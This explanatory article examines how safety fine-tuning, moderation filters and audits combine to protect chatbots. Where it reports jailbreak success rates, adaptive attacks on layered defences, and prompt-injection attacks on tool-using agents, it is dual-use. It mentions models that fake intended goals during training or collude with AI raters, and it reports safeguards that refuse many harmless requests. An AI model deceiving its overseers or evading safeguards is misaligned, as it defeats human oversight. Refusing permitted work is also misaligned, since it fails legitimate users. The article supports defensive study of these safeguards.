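# Safety fine-tuning, content moderation and periodic audits as combined safeguards for chatbots

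## What the three measures are and when each acts

Modern chatbots run on large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece from patterns learned from enormous amounts of writing. They can produce harmful text, such as instructions for a weapon or encouragement to someone thinking about suicide. Companies that run chatbots mostly use three measures to keep such text from users. They train the model to answer safely, screen messages while the service is running, and keep testing the service after release.

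Safety fine-tuning is further training of a language model so that it declines or safely handles harmful requests. A moderation filter is a separate classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that scores a message or reply for harm and triggers an action if the score is above a threshold. A periodic audit is a planned test of a released chatbot against stated criteria, repeated at intervals by the company or outsiders. Auditors often use red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get harmful outputs from the chatbot.

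These safeguards are recent in their present form. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard method for training a chatbot on human preferences in 2022. Markov and colleagues described OpenAI's production moderation classifier in 2023, and Meta released an open one, Llama Guard, the same year. Researchers have mostly studied the safeguards separately. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) criticize their field for usually grading a filter on its own accuracy rather than on the output of the whole pipeline, which is what matters to users.

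It also matters who is responsible for each measure. The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers it to users. Anthropic does both for its Claude apps. The British government's GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about public services, also runs on Claude, but its deployer is a government team that took no part in training the model.

### The path of one message

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which cleaning products they should never mix. Nearly everyone who asks this wants to avoid an accident, but a few people might want to make toxic gas.

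In many services, an input filter run by either the deployer or the developer checks the message first. Some filters are very simple. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from October 2025, pattern-matching code rejects any question that contains an email address, a phone number or a card number. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes another check, in which a language model judges whether the question is an attempt to get round the system's rules and returns pass or fail.

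More often a filter returns a number. Its makers collect texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless and adjust the classifier until it gives high scores to texts like the harmful ones and low scores to the rest. OpenAI's moderation model, for instance, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment, self-harm or violence, which expresses the model's confidence that the content belongs in that category. Someone then has to pick a threshold *t*, and the filter blocks any message that scores above it. If the cleaning question scores 0.35 for illicit advice, it passes at a threshold of 0.5 but is blocked at 0.3. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more innocent ones, and no setting avoids this trade-off unless the classifier separates the two groups perfectly.

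Thresholds can change over time and differ between users. Anthropic writes in *Our Approach to User Safety* that it may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly break its rules. OpenAI warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibrating when it upgrades the underlying model.

Instead of blocking a flagged message, a deployer can send it to a human reviewer or a different model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how the company switches models for this purpose. Classifiers check every request to a Fable model, and when one flags content in an area such as offensive hacking or dual-use biology, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. Anthropic acknowledges that the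 classifiers are deliberately broad and that it is still working to reduce false positives.

An input filter can stop a message before it reaches the model, but it has to act before there is a reply to check. It may therefore block the cleaning question when the model would have responded with a good safety warning.

If the message passes moderation, it reaches the model, and the developer's training shapes its response. The deployer can also steer the model with standing instructions, called a system prompt, but training has already formed the model's habits.

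Developers teach those habits in two main ways, the simpler of which is fine-tuning from examples. Writers or another model produce pairs of requests and good replies, such as a request for a weapon design with a refusal, or a question about cleaning products with a clear warning. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that, given the request, each successive word of the good reply becomes more probable. With enough varied pairs, the model starts to give similar replies to requests that were not in the set, but it is hard to predict how far and in which direction it will generalise. Too many refusals in the examples can produce a model that also refuses harmless requests, such as a worried parent's question about poisons.

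In preference feedback, the chatbot produces two replies to the same request, A and B, and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a number *r*. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of two points means about 88 percent. The developer then has the chatbot generate new replies, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to produce more replies like those that score well. A penalty normally keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from where it began, because it can otherwise learn to produce strange text that scores well but that people would not prefer. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022 that a model could do much of the rating in place of humans, by judging replies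 against a written list of principles.

Both methods change the probabilities of a model's responses without setting a fixed rule, so a tuned model might refuse a given request 98 times in 100 and comply the other two. But tuning allows a wider range of responses than a filter does. It can teach a model to talk carefully with someone in distress, or to answer the harmless part of a question and leave out the dangerous detail (developers call this safe completion).

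The reply may then go through an output filter, which again belongs to the deployer, the developer or both. This filter has more information than one that checks only the user's message, because it can examine the reply, and it can block the text before the user reads it. It still makes mistakes. For example, it may flag a correct warning about toxic fumes because the warning mentions them. OpenAI cautions that a refusal or other safety-minded reply can trigger a flag just because it discusses harmful content.

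Checking replies also takes time. Chatbots usually display text as they generate it, but OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only once the full reply is ready, so a deployer who wants to screen a reply before showing it must hold back the whole text. Hu and colleagues point out that if the model can take actions, such as sending an email, a check on the final reply comes too late to prevent them. In their tests, filtering both user messages and replies let fewer harmful answers through than filtering replies alone, but it also preserved fewer useful ones. They also tried having a model rewrite flagged replies instead of blocking them, with the filter then checking the rewritten version.

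A model's provider may run its own filters behind the deployer's, and the deployer does not control them. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and its successors by risk. It may hold back a reply while it runs further checks, or cut off an individual user, and it can withdraw all access from an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high-risk thresholds. Deployers who download an open model and run it themselves get no such safeguards by default. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that most closed models served over the internet come with some built-in safety mechanism, so it is mainly users of open models who have to assemble their own.

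Finally, the service writes the exchange to a log, which its operator controls within the law and its contracts. Logging doesn't block anything, but it determines what anyone can examine later, and practice varies widely. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, replies and classifier outputs from its developer service for up to 30 days, and it lets approved customers keep their content out of those logs. On its consumer products, Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to *How long do you store my data?*. GOV.UK Chat stores questions and answers for twelve months. If someone discovers a fault after six months, the GOV.UK team can look up what happened, but a business relying on OpenAI's standard logs probably can't unless it kept its own.

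In later review, staff or automated tools search those logs for patterns that no single message reveals, and the company can then act against the account. This can block further messages but comes too late for those already sent. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. These figures are a poor measure of harmful outputs because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions.

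### What an audit adds

Safety fine-tuning changes what the model tends to say, and content moderation stops individual messages. An audit can reveal dangerous answers but doesn't stop them, so its value depends on the repair that follows. If an auditor shows that a chatbot gives dangerous answers in one case out of twenty, the chatbot will continue to do so at the same rate until somebody changes the model or the filter.

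To continue the cleaning products example with invented numbers, suppose an auditor sends 200 requests about household chemicals, half in English and half in Welsh, and gets harmful instructions from two of the English requests and twelve of the Welsh ones. The developer can add Welsh examples to the fine-tuning data and train a new version. Whoever runs the filter can lower its threshold for this category or retrain the classifier on Welsh text. Lowering the threshold is much quicker because it is a setting, but it will also block more Welsh speakers with innocent questions. After any of these fixes, they should run the 200 requests again, along with a set of harmless ones, to see whether the fix worked and what it broke. Repeating earlier tests after a change is called regression testing.

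Some filters shorten this loop. OpenAI offers a classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, that reasons from a written policy, so a deployer can respond to a finding by editing the policy. OpenAI recommends it where harms are changing quickly and label quality matters more than speed.

Log review and auditing are easy to confuse because both happen after release and both help developers fix the chatbot. Log review covers what users happened to ask, while an auditor chooses the questions in advance and can therefore test for a failure that no user has yet encountered or reported.

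### A deployer with some of the measures

GOV.UK Chat is an example of this from an organisation that does not train its own model. In the summer of 2024, the Government Digital Service, which builds the chatbot, was preparing a live pilot. Red-teamers had elicited problematic answers that the team did not believe it could prevent by rewording its instructions to the model. The service's *Output guardrails* (2024), a decision record dated 9 July, describes the team's response.

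The team wanted to check each answer and considered three ways to do it: a separate language-model call for every rule, a single call covering all the rules, or a model fine-tuned on synthetic examples. They chose a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o because it did well on accuracy in their tests and was cheaper and faster than several calls, and because they had a deadline. The team recorded the drawbacks of this choice. Without fine-tuning a model, they would have no evidence for comparing that option with the single call. They would also have to monitor the false-positive rate once the pilot was live. They considered missed harmful answers acceptable in a closed pilot.

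In that record, fine-tuning is a way to build the guardrail, not to change the chatbot itself. The team did not fine-tune the chatbot either. According to its October 2025 record, GOV.UK Chat uses Anthropic's Claude models with no further training, so any safety tuning comes from Anthropic. If an audit finds a recurring fault in the model, the team can tighten a filter, change the model's instructions or switch to another model, but it cannot retrain the current one.

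The team could carry out the rest of the loop, and did. By November 2024 it had strengthened its guardrails in response to earlier testing, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Later assessments with the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, found the system resilient overall but did not guarantee that every attack would fail. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes guardrails before and after generation, with live monitoring that passes possible problems to human reviewers, and announces that the chatbot is opening to all users of the GOV.UK app. These documents are decent evidence that findings led to repairs, but none gives a rate of harmful answers before and after a change, so they don't show how much the repairs achieved.

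### A developer with all three

Anthropic trains its models, runs its own filters and tests what it has released. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's Safeguards team coordinates this work. The team discusses with the fine-tuning staff which behaviours Claude should and should not show. It worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on self-harm and passed what it learned to the training staff, so that Claude would respond with some nuance and not simply refuse to engage. While the service runs, classifiers that are versions of Claude look for particular kinds of violation. When a classifier flags something, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply entirely.

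Anthropic describes several ways to fix problems. When testing flags a harmful output, the team can work with the fine-tuning staff to update the reward models, or it can adjust the system prompt of a model already in service. Before the launch of a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, evaluators found that the tool could help people produce spam, and the team built new methods to detect this. During the 2024 American election, the company worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, to test when Claude might give out-of-date voting information. In response, it added a banner, which is neither tuning nor moderation, to point users to authoritative sources.

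Most of the formal testing in that account takes place before release, so Anthropic's July 2026 summary of its voluntary commitments is a better source on periodic audits. It lists evaluations at defined intervals (aimed at catastrophic risks), outside testers including the AI Security Institute and the American evaluator METR, and a bug bounty that pays people who find holes in the classifiers. According to the summary, the company also updates its classifiers based on how people use the models. All this is the company's description of its own work. It establishes that the parts exist and connect, but not how many harmful replies they prevent, which would take numbers to show.

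### Four numbers

The evidence on these safeguards relies mainly on four quantities, which are easier to tell apart with an example. An imaginary chatbot service handles 1,000 turns, each consisting of one user message and whatever the service returns. In 900 turns the user makes a harmless request, and in the other 100 the user deliberately tries to obtain something harmful.

| Outcome of the turn | Harmless requests | Deliberate attempts |
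|---|---|---|
| User sees a safe, relevant reply | 855 | 30 |
| User sees an off-topic reply | 16 | 0 |
| Model gives a generic refusal | 9 | 0 |
| Filter blocks the turn | 18 | 60 |
| User sees a harmful reply | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

*Attack success rate* is the share of deliberate attempts that obtain a harmful answer, here 10 out of 100, or 10 percent. *Harmful exposure* is the share of all turns that end with a harmful reply on the user's screen, here 12 out of 1,000, or 1.2 percent. Two of those 12 replies went to people who asked for nothing harmful. *Usefulness* is the share of all turns that end with a safe, relevant reply on the screen, here 885 out of 1,000, or 88.5 percent. A *false refusal* is a harmless request that gets no answer, whether the model declined it or a filter blocked it. There are 27, or 3 percent of the harmless requests.

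The top row includes 30 deliberate attempts because the definitions of usefulness and harmful exposure used here come from Hu and colleagues, who count a refusal as relevant if it engages with what the person asked and irrelevant if it is a stock phrase. A chatbot can therefore be useful while refusing a request. Oddly, a courteous refusal of an innocent question may also count as useful. Their measure of over-blocking is also narrower than false refusal. It counts only harmless requests that end in a block, as a share of all turns, which here would be 18 out of 1,000.

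Attack success rate and harmful exposure can differ widely, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. If only one turn in a thousand were an attack, the attack success rate of this service would still be 10 percent, but harmful exposure would fall to about 0.2 percent, and almost all of it would affect people asking ordinary questions. In 2024, the Government Digital Service told the public that its chatbot could be manipulated but that a typical user was highly unlikely to see the result, which conceded that attacks could succeed while claiming that exposure was low.

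A filter that only blocks replies can lower harmful exposure, but it cannot improve the replies that get through, so adding one leaves usefulness unchanged at best.

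## When a second safeguard helps: the probability argument and its tests

A filter that makes a chatbot less useful is worth adding only if it stops harmful replies that the model's own training would have let through. The usual argument that it will is based on probability. Suppose safety fine-tuning fails on one harmful request in ten and a moderation filter also misses one in ten. If the two fail independently, the filter will miss a tenth of the requests that get past the model, so only 1 percent of harmful requests will end in a harmful reply. A third independent safeguard of the same quality would bring this down to 0.1 percent. A company that cannot build one excellent safeguard could apparently get the same protection from a few mediocre ones.

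The multiplication only works if the misses are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Let p1 and p2 be the shares of the same set of harmful inputs that two safeguards miss. The share that both miss is

p1p2 + r√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)),

where r is the correlation of their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the safeguards miss exactly the same inputs. To derive the formula, give each input a score of 1 for a safeguard that misses it and 0 for a safeguard that catches it. The average scores are then p1 and p2, and the share that both miss is the average of the two scores multiplied together. That average always equals the product of the separate averages plus the covariance of the scores. The covariance is r times the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1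 − p)).

If both safeguards miss 10 percent, each standard deviation is 0.3 and the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09r.

| Correlation of misses (r) | Share that both miss | Share of the first safeguard's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

So at r = 0.5, a filter that catches 90 percent of harmful requests when tested alone catches only 45 percent of those the model fails to refuse. The pair still lets through about half as much as either safeguard would alone, but more than five times as much as it would if the two failed independently.

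The correlation is hard to interpret without the miss rates. If one safeguard misses 10 percent of inputs and the other misses 50 percent, r cannot rise above 0.33, because the weaker safeguard must miss some inputs that the stronger one catches. At 0.33, the weaker safeguard adds nothing because it misses everything the stronger one misses, even though the correlation seems moderate.

All three quantities also depend on the set of inputs. A filter's and a model's misses might be nearly unrelated on ordinary traffic but closely related on messages from someone searching for requests that get past both. A low correlation on ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence that the correlation will be low under attack.

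Adding safeguards can also increase false refusals, because a harmless request gets an answer only if every safeguard lets it through. The total is the sum of each safeguard's false refusals, minus any overlap. If two safeguards each wrongly stop 5 percent of harmless requests, together they stop 9.75 percent if their errors are independent, and seven such safeguards stop about 30 percent. If they all stop the same harmless requests, the total stays at 5 percent. Overlap between safeguards therefore limits false refusals, but it also removes the benefit of layering. Because harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, a few extra percentage points of false refusals can affect more people than the added protection does.

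### Why safeguards miss the same things

Failures are correlated when two safeguards miss the same inputs more often than chance would produce. This can happen even if the safeguards share no parts. Suppose 90 percent of harmful requests are easy to recognise and each safeguard misses 2 percent of them, while the other 10 percent are hard and each safeguard misses 82 percent of those. Each safeguard then misses 10 percent overall. Even if the misses are independent within the easy group and within the hard group, 6.8 percent of all harmful requests get past both safeguards, a correlation (r) of 0.64. Eckhardt and Lee made the same point about software in 1985, arguing that uneven difficulty is enough to make separately written versions of a program fail together.

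Engineers call a condition that defeats several protections at once a common cause, and chatbot safeguards have many possible ones. If a developer uses the same labelled examples to tune the model and to train the filter, both will probably be weak against any kind of harm missing from those examples. If nearly all the examples are in English, both may work poorly in Welsh.

An audit does not block messages, so it is not a layer in this calculation, but it can miss the same failures as the layers do. A team that grades its audit with its own moderation filter will count as safe every harmful reply that the filter misses.

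Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied the idea to AI safety techniques. They imagine ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together one time in ten, which is worse than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred.

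They then considered seven real or proposed techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that only pretends during training to have the intended goals. Five of the seven conditions could defeat training on human preferences. The same five could defeat training on an AI's preferences, as could collusion between the model and its AI rater. All six could also defeat a third method, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Six of the seven techniques depended on training that generalises safely to new situations.

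Human and AI feedback are both standard ways of tuning chatbots, so if Dung and Mai are right, using both adds little protection over using one. But they reached these judgements by argument and call them exploratory. Knowing that a condition could defeat two techniques is also not enough to calculate the correlation in the formula, which depends on how often the condition occurs and how often each technique then fails. Dung and Mai were mainly concerned with catastrophes from much more capable systems, and they left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they considered promising additions because these work so differently. Their analysis is a reason to measure the overlap between tuning, filters and audits, but they don't estimate it.

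### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, tried to measure the overlap directly. They released a first version in August 2026 and have since revised it heavily. They put seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023:

- a guard classifier, which is a moderation filter that checks both the prompt and the reply
- two statistical filters, one for improbable wording and one for unusual tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes)
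- two probes, small classifiers that read the chatbot model's internal activations instead of its text, one at an early stage of processing and one in the middle
- a standing instruction that encourages the model to refuse harmful requests
- a voting method, which has the model answer several altered copies of a prompt and returns a reply of the majority kind, refusal or answer.

The test used 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and an automated attack that adapted to whatever safeguard was in place. Three runs gave 300 attempts per configuration, and a separate language model graded whether each reply was harmful.

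On the more weakly aligned model, Vicuna-7B, the attack succeeded 74 percent of the time with no safeguard. Without the attack, the model gave harmful answers to only 7 percent of the prompts. The guard classifier alone cut attack success to 3 percent. The voting method reduced it to 65 percent, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

Alotaibi and colleagues distinguish three senses in which safeguards can fail together. One is whether an attacker can reach the same harmful behaviours past either safeguard. They tested this by attacking each safeguard separately and comparing which of the 100 behaviours they obtained. Among the fifteen pairs without the guard, the correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65. In their control, two runs of the same attack against the bare model, with no safeguard, correlated at 0.62 on average. The correlations for the pairs were not reliably higher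 than this, so they cannot show that two safeguards share a weakness. Most of the agreement arose because some behaviours are much easier to obtain than others. Once they accounted for this, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

The formula concerns whether two safeguards miss the same input. Alotaibi and colleagues gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. The guard blocked 786, the middle probe 30, the unusual-token filter 7, and the improbable-wording filter and the early probe none. The last two had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked anything. A team that computed this correlation without also testing the model without safeguards might mistake it for evidence of a deep shared weakness.

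Finally, deployers care most about how often an attack defeats the whole stack. Six assembled combinations of safeguards were attacked on Vicuna, and the results were compared with a prediction. The predicted rate was the share of behaviours that the attacker had obtained past every safeguard in the combination when attacking each one separately.

| Safeguards in place | Attack success, measured | Predicted from separate tests | Best single member |
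|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Both statistical filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal instruction | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Unusual-token filter and voting | 66% | 59% | 65% |

The full stack failed 7 times in 300 and the guard alone 9 times, a difference far too small to be meaningful. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. Together, the six layers without the guard beat the best single layer among them by about 7 points, but this was less than half the gain predicted from separate tests.

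Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to interactions between the safeguards when they are combined. For the pairs, randomness in the attack could also explain it, because the prediction counts a behaviour only if separate runs of the attack all obtained it. If two safeguards did nothing, each would let through 74 percent of behaviours. Two runs of this attack correlate at about 0.62, so by the formula both would succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67 percent. The real figure would still be 74 percent, leaving a gap of 7 points without any interaction. The gaps for the four real pairs were 7 to 9 points. With six runs, at least one is more likely to fail by chance, so the same effect probably explains part of the 10-point gap for the six layers too. Alotaibi and colleagues' advice to attack the assembled system still holds, since testing the safeguards separately led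 to a wrong prediction under either explanation.

The revision is another reason for caution, because the direction of the error reversed between versions. In the first version, an attack on the six layers without the guard found no successful prompt, although separate tests had predicted 19 percent. The revision repeated every attack three times with independent random choices, because in the first version two safeguards could face the same sequence of attempts. It also set the safeguards' thresholds on outside data. The newer figures are more reliable, but they come from one stack.

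### What seven layers cost

JailbreakBench pairs its harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. Vicuna refused 8 of the harmless prompts with no safeguard, 26 with the guard and 39 with the refusal instruction. If the full stack left unanswered only the prompts that went unanswered under at least one safeguard tested alone, the total would be 60. It actually left 83 unanswered. Compared with the guard alone, the full stack prevented two more successes in 300 attacks and left 57 more harmless prompts unanswered.

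Randomness in the attack can't explain this gap, because there was no attack and the result was the same in all three repetitions. The stack refused 23 prompts that no single safeguard had refused. The safeguards interfere with one another here because the refusal instruction and the voting method both change how the model produces its reply, which alters the activations that the probes read.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, traced this kind of interference step by step in AI agents that use tools such as email and file storage. They tested defences against malicious instructions hidden in the material those agents read. With no defence, the agent completed 80 percent of harmless tasks and 13.3 percent of attacks succeeded. With one pair of defences, the agent still completed 77.5 percent of tasks and only 0.4 percent of attacks succeeded. With a stack of four defences,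 no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 tasks.

Chen and colleagues attributed 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between defences. In one task, a defence added marker characters to all text from outside, including a file's identification number, and the agent then couldn't find the file. For the stack of four, keeping a record of where each piece of cleaned text came from raised task completion from 5 to 35 percent. The stack of four was also no safer than the pair, as each failed 8 percent of the time against attacks designed for it. A chatbot that only writes text has fewer handovers that can go wrong than these agents had, but the results for the voting method and refusal instruction on Vicuna suggest that the problem isn't confined to agents.

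The harmless prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones, so the 83 percent figure is not a forecast for ordinary users. At the same threshold, the middle probe blocked 26 percent of these prompts but under 2 percent of general instructions. A service whose users often ask about medicines, crime or security would block more harmless requests than one that helps people write letters.

### A more strongly aligned model

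Alotaibi and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that refuses far more readily. The attack succeeded on about 15 of 100 behaviours with no safeguard, and on 1.3 percent with the guard. The other six layers together let through 6.3 percent, compared with a predicted 1.3 percent, while the refusal instruction alone let through 5.3 percent. With all seven layers, none of the 300 attempts succeeded. But Llama-2 refused half of the matched harmless prompts with no safeguard, and all of them with all seven layers.

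The fall from 74 to 15 percent does not isolate the effect of safety fine-tuning. The two models start from the same base model, but their developers trained them on different conversations with different methods, and safety was only one of the differences. A fair test would compare one model before and after safety tuning, with everything else fixed.

The 15 percent also underestimates what an attacker could achieve. Alotaibi and colleagues took prompts that the automated attack had found against the voting method and tried them on the bare Llama-2 model, where they succeeded on 42 of 100 behaviours. The attack had missed the model's weak points in the first run, so some of Llama-2's apparent advantage over Vicuna is due to a limit of the attack.

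The Llama-2 results show that block rate can mislead anyone adding a filter to a well-tuned model. The middle probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, or 64 percent, but the model would have refused nearly all of those anyway. The unusual-token filter blocked only 295, but many of those would otherwise have succeeded, so a deployer who chose between the two by block rate would pick the wrong one. A better measure is how many harmful replies the filter prevents, which requires running the same inputs with and without it.

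### How far to trust the figures

All these attack success rates depend on an automated grader. When it graded the same text twice, its verdict on whether the reply was harmful changed 4.7 percent of the time. It declined to grade 240 of 8,003 replies, and a second grader from another developer judged 167 of those to be harmful. The two graders agreed on 78 to 87 percent of the Vicuna replies that both graded, which is only fair to moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

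One author then labelled 618 replies, mostly ones that were hard to grade automatically, without seeing the automated labels. The author labelled 494 of them harmful, while the automated graders labelled 402 harmful. Using the human labels where they existed raised measured attack success by up to 6 points, depending on the safeguard. Errors of this size can't account for the difference between 74 percent and 3 percent, but they are larger than the differences between each pair and its stronger safeguard alone. Those pairs might therefore help or hurt by a few points without the experiment showing it.

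A more serious problem is that the guard's 3 percent holds for only one kind of attack. Alotaibi and colleagues tried a second kind, with about a thirtieth of the search effort, and it got past the guard 19 percent of the time. This attack succeeded 22 percent of the time against the undefended model, so the guard appears to have made little difference. The comparison may slightly understate the guard's effect, because the attack had more tries against defended models than against the undefended one. Even so, a team that tested only the first attack would not have known that the second got past its filter more than six times as often.

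This also weakens the case against layering. The other six safeguards looked redundant because the guard was nearly perfect against the first attack. They might help more where the guard is weak. But the results for the second attack cover only single safeguards, so it's unclear whether the full stack would have done better than 19 percent.

### Two filters that both work

The pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and colleagues assembled were a poor test of layering in one respect, because none included the guard. They mostly combined safeguards that did nothing against the attack, and no theory predicts that combining two ineffective safeguards will help.

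*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 15 defences against published attacks that were chosen for their success against undefended models and not adapted to the defences. The paper combined filters that check the model's reply. Averaged over five attacks and two older models, Llama Guard, Meta's open classifier, reduced attack success by 67 percent on its own, and a second classifier, WildGuard, reduced it by 71 percent. Together they reduced it by 84 percent. Adding a third classifier raised the reduction to 87 percent, and a fourth raised it to 88 percent.

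So a second good filter helped. The first pair would have achieved a reduction of about 90 percent if their misses had been independent, and 71 percent if their misses had overlapped completely. The actual result lies between the two, as expected if the misses partly overlap, and leaves little for the third and fourth filters to catch. This comparison is only rough, because the figures are averages and because Luo and Han counted a harmful goal as reached if any of several attempts succeeded.

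Luo and Han also tested their recommended combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 250 harmless prompts that look risky. Without added defences, neither model refused any of these prompts.

| Combination | Reduction in attack success (GPT / Gemini) | False refusals (GPT / Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Two filters on the prompt | 90% / 85% | 1.2% / 1.2% |
| Two filters on the prompt, two on the reply | 92% / 96% | 8.0% / 7.2% |
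| Six safeguards, including one that rewords the prompt | 100% / 96% | 7.6% / 8.0% |

Going from two filters to four increased protection by 11 points on Gemini but only 2 on GPT, with roughly the same increase in false refusals. The right number of layers evidently depends on the model. Luo and Han left out the most advanced commercial models because hardly any attacks succeeded against them in pilot runs, leaving almost nothing for an extra layer to improve. Fixed attacks are also easier to defend against. The guard's failure against the second attack on Vicuna shows how much a different attack can change the result.

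### Layers of different kinds

If similar safeguards miss similar cases, a deployer might do better with a second layer that works in a completely different way. The best measurement of this comes from outside chatbots. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied gates that decide whether to allow an AI agent's next action, such as deleting a database. One gate was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Yang ran them all on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block.

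Two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.1 percent, but they both missed 5.2 percent, or 29 actions. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43, close to the r = 0.5 in the worked example. The fixed rules missed 13.4 percent, more than either of these judges alone. Yet the rules and one of these judges together missed only 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent.

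Yang expresses such results as a number of equivalent layers, meaning the number of independent safeguards, each with the pair's typical miss rate, that would let through the same share. For the two judges this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of a layer. On a stricter count, where referral to a human is also a miss, pairs of judges equalled 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with any one judge equalled 1.9 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The misses of a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek correlated with those of the American models about as strongly as the American models' misses correlated with one another.

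This does not prove that the rules and the judges fail independently. Yang set a standard for independence before running the test, and none of the four pairs of rules and judge met it, mostly because there were too few joint misses to tell. The rules looked only about halfway independent on another research team's collection of risky commands, where every gate missed most cases. Yang also compares the judges' correlations with the 0.30 to 0.75 range reported in the first version of the seven-safeguard experiment. The revised version showed that repeated attacks on a bare model can produce correlations of that size, so the resemblance means less than it seems to.

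A judge's measured miss rate also depends on how referrals to human reviewers are counted. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person instead of blocking them. Counting those referrals as catches made it the most accurate judge, with a miss rate of 1.4 percent. Counting them as misses raised the rate to 9.8 percent, and changing the counting method reversed five of Yang's conclusions. A chatbot operator that sends flagged messages to reviewers would have the same difficulty measuring its miss rate unless it knew how many the reviewers caught in time.

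A different kind of layer also has to work well on its own. Yang's default rules were not written for areas such as cloud security, and there they missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions. Even if their misses were fully independent of a judge's, they would let through about half of what the judge missed. Yang then added rules for cloud systems. On the stricter count, this cut the rule set's overall miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, but it added nothing to any combination of three judges, because at least one judge in each combination had already caught each additional action. Yang did not test chatbots or attackers who adapted to the gates, and fixed patterns are probably easier to avoid for someone who knows them.

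## What safety fine-tuning achieves, from comparisons of models

Comparing Vicuna with Llama-2 could not show how much safety fine-tuning achieves, because the two models' training also differed in other ways. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) came closer to a fair test in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, where they trained two versions of an OpenAI model that were meant to differ only in the method of safety training. Both versions had safety training, so the experiment compares two methods rather than a tuned model with an untuned one.

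### From refusing requests to checking replies

OpenAI had traditionally trained its chatbots to either answer a request fully or refuse it outright. This works well for openly malicious requests, but it is fragile because the model has to infer the user's intent from the wording. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 listed components in response to the one that read like an engineering exercise, but refused the other, which was only slightly more suggestive of a real plan.

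Having to either refuse or answer in full is especially awkward for dual-use requests, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. A detailed question about a virus could come from a student or from someone planning an attack. Refusing all such questions fails the students, while answering them all in full will sometimes help an attacker.

Safe-completion training focuses more on what the reply contains than on what the user intends. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour around whether a reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods that car thieves use, but not a working procedure. If the user states a clear wish to cause harm, however, the model should politely decline, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information.

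### How the training works

The first stage is fine-tuning from examples. The developers give a reasoning model a safety-related prompt and the written policy for that category of harm, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, screens out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the chatbot to produce the same reasoning and answer, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

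OpenAI had already used this procedure for o3, but with only two outcomes, comply or refuse. The newer version teaches three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail
- a refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

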